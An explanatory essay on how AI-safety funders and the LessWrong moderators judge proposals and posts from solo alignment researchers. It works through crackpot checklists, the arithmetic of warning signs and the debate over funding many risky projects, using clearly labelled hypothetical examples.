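Linch also described an application that sounded promising, though something in the applicant's history made Linch slightly uneasy. Before Linch could investigate properly, another funder paid for the project, apparently without doing the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If the other funder had been as cautious, the project might never have happened, and Linch would have had no reason to doubt the decision not to fund it.

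Funders can spread a mistake by sharing their opinions. Linch thought they should share what outside experts had said about whether an applicant's work was new, because the next funder might not know whom to ask. A commenter called Yellow objected that these were subjective judgements, one of them from a mere acquaintance, and that each funder should form its own. Linch had conceded in the post that funders who coordinate well may be more likely to make the same errors. If three funders rely on one specialist, a solo researcher's work has been reviewed only once, though she may think three people independently found it inadequate.

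Most rejections have duller causes. According to Linch, the usual one is that the likely results don't justify the cost. Another manager of the fund once gave much the same answer, and said that the second most common problem was too little evidence that the applicant would do the work well. The manager's more specific reasons included these:

- The applicant wants to answer a question that doesn't seem important.
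- The method doesn't look like a good way to answer the question.
- The proposal solves one part of a problem, but the real difficulty lies elsewhere.
- The project would need exceptional skill, and the applicant has neither a track record nor a referee whose judgement the manager trusts.
- The applicant's earlier research on similar topics wasn't very good.

A solo researcher may not hear the first three objections until a funder raises them, or may never hear them. The fund received so many requests for feedback that it began giving feedback only on applications where a manager particularly wanted to. Byrnes was fortunate to get a rejection with an exact account of what was missing.

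The same manager didn't expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety. For someone with a doctorate in physics, for example, the manager would consider how impressive their work was by the standards of physics, what the referees said and whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic. The manager thought that paying capable people to find out whether they suited the field was a very good use of money, because success could lead to a career of useful research. The manager set a higher bar for research proposals from acquaintances.

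### How a more recent fund scores applications

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team had earlier made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, publishes its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. In June 2025, its managers most wanted a clear "theory of change", meaning a concrete account of how the work would reduce the risk from AI. They preferred applicants with a record of valuable work but were very open to people from other fields who showed promise. They accepted a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough.

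One manager studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, and the project passes some final checks.

Averaging scores favours projects that everyone quite likes. If three managers each give a routine experiment +3, it passes. If one manager gives a strange new theory +5 and the other two give it +1, the average is 2.3 and it fails. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers tried to avoid this by giving extra weight to a colleague who was very excited about an application, and they made many grants that at least one of them would have rejected. This gives unusual ideas a better chance, but it also means that an applicant with a new theory needs to persuade only one manager.

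Applicants near the funding threshold can have strong records. On the Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised list of borderline cases, one applicant who wants $60,000 for six months of independent safety research has published in major machine-learning venues and expanded a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another, who wants $6,000 to do interpretability research at weekends, has also published and has a full-time job in industry. The fund didn't reveal which applications it had accepted, but a solo researcher with only an untested theory to show would be competing with people like these.

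### Theory that the managers couldn't assess

In early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants worth $923,150 and published its reasons for many of them. Three went to people doing independent "deconfusion" research, meant to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. One researcher wanted to study safe exploration by looking at how organisms and ecosystems cope with mutations. Another hoped to prove what particular AI systems can and can't represent internally. The third planned to use several branches of mathematics and neuroscience to describe how abstractions fit together.

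The manager who recommended all three thought their research directions were promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He disclosed he had founded a company with one of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess the quality of the work later.

A good conversation is some evidence, because it is hard to talk well about a subject for hours without understanding it. But it tests the person more than the theory, and a fascinating person can have a wrong theory. The later assessment was therefore the more important safeguard, although it came after the fund had decided to pay, and the assessors belonged to an institute with its own strong views on alignment.

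A different manager was more doubtful about a grant to a doctoral student who was studying how to stop AI systems from having large side effects. He and several other researchers thought such research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how the student approached the work and because people whose judgement he trusted were excited by it. He wrote that readers shouldn't take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction and that he probably wouldn't have recommended it without those people's support.

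In both cases, the managers relied partly on people they trusted for a judgement they couldn't make themselves. This is sensible, but it leaves out a researcher who has worked alone for years, because the people the funder trusts may never have read her work. She can improve her chances by getting one respected specialist to read it before she applies.

An AI forecasting researcher who had recently left an organisation got a grant in the same round. The manager warned that if she applied again to work alone, they would want to spend much more time reading her output and asking how she had chosen her questions.

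### Checklists for crank-like work

Scientists have written several checklists for deciding whether a strange theory deserves attention. *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962), an early example, has 13 items. Some cover the work, including whether other people can verify it, whether it makes predictions and whether its author has done controlled experiments. Others cover the author, including humility and "paranoia". Another item is the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that because people were wrong to laugh at Robert Fulton's steamboat, they must also be wrong to laugh at the author.

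Gruenberger tried the list on a recognised scientist, a widely discredited crackpot and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose case he considered still open to debate in 1962. This table applies the list to "goal inertia", the hypothetical theory that began when a researcher saw a small model learn slowly. Each item is worth one point to keep the arithmetic simple. The second column is for the full theory, and the third is for the hunch behind it, that longer training on one task makes a model slower to learn a second. In this example, she has tested the hunch against a control model and published the code.

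| Gruenberger's item | Full theory | Plain hunch |
|---|---|---|
| Public verifiability | 0 | 1 |
| Predictability | 0 | 1 |
| Controlled experimentation | 0 | 1 |
| Occam's razor (no needless assumptions) | 0 | 1 |
| Communication | 0 | 1 |
| Fruitfulness (it leads to further work) | 0 | 0 |
| Authority (experts support it) | 0 | 0 |
| Humility and open-mindedness | 2 | 2 |
| No Fulton non sequitur, paranoia, "dollar complex" or "statistics compulsion" | 4 | 4 |
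| **Total out of 13** | **6** | **11** |

The full theory gets all six of its points because its author is modest and polite. If she were arrogant, both scores would fall equally, but neither idea would be less likely to be true. The last two rows therefore don't help a reader judge the theory. The plain hunch fails on fruitfulness and authority, as does every new idea from an unknown person.

The best-known list of warning signs is *The Crackpot Index* (1998), a humorous scoring system with a serious purpose, written by the mathematical physicist John Baez. It scores people who claim to have revolutionised physics. Scores start at −5, and higher is worse. The index adds 10 points for each new term used without a proper definition, 20 for emailing Baez to complain about the index, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete, testable predictions.

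Suppose the author of "goal inertia" presents it as a revolution in alignment. It makes no testable predictions, and her four new terms all depend on one that she hasn't properly defined. If she also begins by saying that she has worked on the theory for three years, and stresses that she did it alone, her score is

−5 + 50 + (4 × 10) + 10 + 10 = 105.

She can lower this score to 85 by deleting the sentence about herself, which doesn't improve the theory. A false statement adds only one point, plus five more if she sticks to it after careful correction. The index describes well how crank-like work tends to sound, but the score doesn't measure how wrong the work is.

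The items about evidence and definitions apply well to alignment. Those about contradicting established theories are less useful, because alignment has few theories as well established as quantum mechanics. The 50-point item applies only to people who claim their work is revolutionary, so a researcher who says she has a rough idea and doesn't yet know how to test it scores no points on that item.

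Mathematicians need similar lists because checking a long proof can take weeks. In January 2008, several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a preprint that claimed to solve a famous problem. He hadn't read it, three of his blog's readers thought it looked good, and the author soon withdrew the claim. Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, then asked how somebody could decide in ten minutes whether such a paper was worth reading. Several of his signs also suit theoretical work on alignment:

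- **The argument would prove too much.** If an argument that one training method makes models honest works equally well for a method that has already failed, something is wrong with it.
- **The result contradicts a known impossibility theorem, which the paper never mentions.** Aaronson had spent four months proving one such theorem and could afterwards reject papers that violated it without reading them.
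- **The claim weakens along the way.** The abstract promises a proof, but the conclusion says that the method "seems to work".
- **The paper doesn't discuss what stopped earlier attempts.** Aaronson added this one after a reader suggested it.
- **The techniques look too weak for the problem.** Aaronson compares this to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing.

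Aaronson considers the last of these signs, weak techniques, the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. Experts can disagree about whether a paper shows it. In 2002, three computer scientists published the first method proven to determine quickly, in every case, whether a number is prime, and their result was correct. One reader thought the paper showed three of Aaronson's signs, including weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed because he had noticed a large new idea when he first read the paper.

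Aaronson's first sign, that the authors don't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, had exceptions too. He originally listed the only two researchers he knew of who had produced breakthroughs without it, and the first commenter added a third. This sign must be less useful now that a language model can typeset anyone's paper.

Aaronson warned that a paper can show several of the signs and be right, or show none and be wrong. He could find out how well the signs worked, because in mathematics it eventually becomes clear whether a claim is true. A funder who rejects a theory about AI systems that nobody has built may never learn whether the theory was right.

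He also advised people who want a useful answer from an academic they don't know to explain why they chose that person, keep the email to a couple of paragraphs, and ask one clear question rather than send a manifesto. Many academics still won't reply to a solo researcher who does this, but her email won't look like the ones they have learned to ignore.

### Getting past a forum's moderators

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first submission before it appears. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced the rejection system, lists the standard reasons for turning a submission down. Several match the signs in the first table. For example, a post may ignore relevant earlier discussion or show muddled reasoning, such as strange premises that its author doesn't justify. Another reason, "missing some rationality basics", covers authors who don't make predictions, define their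 terms or say how uncertain they are. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* includes a draft explanation for rejected authors, which also begins with posts that fail to build on well-known objections.

Moderators also reject posts for reasons that have little to do with whether the idea is right. One rejection category, "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", doesn't require the moderator to have found a mistake. Moderators may also send back a long post because the introduction doesn't make the main point clear enough for them to judge it. In recent notices, they advise people posting about AI to write something short that focuses on their strongest argument, because moderators receive too many long essays to review them all thoroughly. Writing this short version may be the most useful exercise a solo researcher does that year, though it is difficult for someone with a large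 private framework.

Language models have made LessWrong's moderators stricter. A long, fluent essay used to be evidence of effort, but it no longer is. By May 2026, new authors could receive an automated rejection for work that a language model had generated, co-written or even edited. LessWrong also changed its general policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, posted by March 2026. Authors can now put AI-written text in marked blocks, which the automatic detector skips. But the moderators compare a first post to a job application, and a first post that a model helped write will probably be rejected.

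These rules catch many of the claimed chatbot-assisted breakthroughs that eggsyntax wrote a guide about. They can also catch work by a researcher who did her own thinking and asked a model to correct her English. Earlier versions of the notice invited authors to write to the moderators if they thought the detector was wrong.

The moderators admit that they make mistakes and often disagree with one another, so they publish the rejected posts, usually with a reason. Authors can appeal privately or raise the matter in a public thread. Outsiders could use this archive to test the warning signs. They could give specialists a random mix of rejected and accepted first posts, hide the decisions, and count how many of the posts the specialists judged good had been rejected.

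Other sites have used much blunter rules. For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a server where social scientists post papers, turned away most papers about AI models, including theories about AI's future, however careful they were. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society. Cohen (2026), SocArXiv's director, explained that the restriction was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy.

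### What a sign can do with 1,000 proposals

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are valuable. If a warning sign appears in 60% of the worthless proposals and 30% of the valuable ones, it is twice as common among the worthless ones.

If the funder rejects every proposal with the sign, it rejects 588 worthless proposals and six valuable ones, which is 30% of the valuable proposals. Of the 406 that remain, 14 are valuable, so the valuable share rises only from 2% to 3.4%.

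The table compares this rule with some others, on the assumption that a second sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Rule | Worthless proposals rejected | Valuable proposals rejected | Valuable share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject nothing | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Reject if one particular sign is present | 588 | 6 | 3.4% |
| Reject if either of two signs is present | 823 | 10 | 5.9% |
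| Reject only if both signs are present | 353 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Question everyone who shows the first sign, and reject those with poor answers | 529 | 1 | 4.0% |

The last row shows the result if five of the six applicants with valuable projects answer well, and 10% of those with worthless projects also pass. Questioning then keeps almost all the good projects, and they make up a larger share of what remains than if applicants were rejected on the sign alone. But questioning 594 applicants for ten minutes each would take 99 hours.

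In practice, these signs are unlikely to be independent. Someone who hasn't read earlier work will often invent new terms because she doesn't know the existing ones. The second sign then adds less evidence than the table suggests, and a reader who counts both may become too confident.

All these percentages are invented, and more accurate signs would give better results. But valuable proposals are so rare in this example that even with an excellent sign, a funder that paid for every unmarked proposal would fund mostly worthless ones. A sign that marked 95% of the worthless proposals and only 5% of the valuable ones would leave 49 worthless and 19 valuable proposals unmarked.

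A funder would have to follow the projects it rejects to learn the real rates. Linch did this in one case, thanks to the other funder. A more systematic method would be to fund a few randomly chosen rejected proposals and see how they turn out, though some funders would find this hard to explain to their donors.

### Should a funder worry about failures?

If one project in a hundred can make up for all the others, a funder might do better to ignore weak warning signs and accept many failures. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, argued for something close to this in a comment on Linch's post. He thought longtermist funding was more like investing in very young companies, where an investor can lose money on 99 as long as the hundredth is Facebook, than like choosing students for Harvard, where each bad choice lowers the quality of the class.

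Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the account of Leverage Research, replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, but a bad grant can do harm. For instance, a funder might pay a combative and unconvincing person to promote AI safety, or support someone who carelessly publishes dangerous information.

Chen agreed that this was a real concern but thought its importance depended on how large and how common the harms were. He gave two examples, each with 100 projects:

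| | Very good projects | Harmful projects | Projects with almost no effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | 95 | +600 |
| Second example | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

In the first example, Chen would fund widely rather than try to pick the ten best. In the second, careful selection matters because a funder who pays for everything does more harm than good. His intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look especially good at the start. He mentioned his own company, Manifold, which two funders turned down before another funded it.

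The warning sign from the previous example can be tried on both sets of projects. Suppose it removes 30% of the very good projects, on average, and 60% of all the rest, including the harmful ones. The average totals become:

- First example: (0.7 × 1,000) − (0.4 × 400) = +540
- Second example: (0.7 × 2,000) − (0.4 × 3,000) = +200

So the same sign makes the first set slightly worse and the second set far better. Chen and Kaufman could agree about how reliable a sign is and still disagree about whether to use it.

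The answer also depends on what else the money could do. In the first example, rejecting on the sign lowers the total by 60 units, but it also saves the cost of about 60 grants. Rejecting is still worthwhile if the money for each grant could do more than about one unit of good elsewhere, which is a thousandth of the value of one very good project. Chen's argument is therefore strongest when a funder has plenty of money and few other good uses for it.

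It isn't clear how much harm solo alignment research can do. A theory that nobody reads can't do much damage, but the AI Risk Mitigation Fund worries about research that speeds up AI progress or makes a dangerous system look safe. A Long-Term Future Fund manager also feared that weak work could harm a young field, because capable newcomers would find it amateurish and go elsewhere.

A critic of the fund replied that people soon forget weak work, and that having a few managers choose what they think others will admire is likely to produce herd behaviour. The critic cited a list of 34 cases in which referees had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. The list shows that experts sometimes reject excellent work, which is a good reason for funders to differ in their tastes. But it doesn't show how often, because nobody lists the forgettable papers that referees rightly rejected.

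Chen's totals also leave out the harm a failed project can do to the researcher. This harm was partly why the Long-Term Future Fund was cautious about people who wanted to work alone for a long time. One of its managers tended to set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research. When someone concluded that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers, another manager disagreed, saying that hardly any other funder had supported as many of them. He expected many great things to come from independent research, but thought it was a trap for some people, who would waste their abilities and might be miserable.

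The critic pointed out that graduate school can also waste a person's abilities, and lasts five to ten times as long. The manager replied that the risk doesn't grow in proportion, because many students leave when a doctorate doesn't suit them. He added that he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. The critic then suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times, but he wasn't sure.
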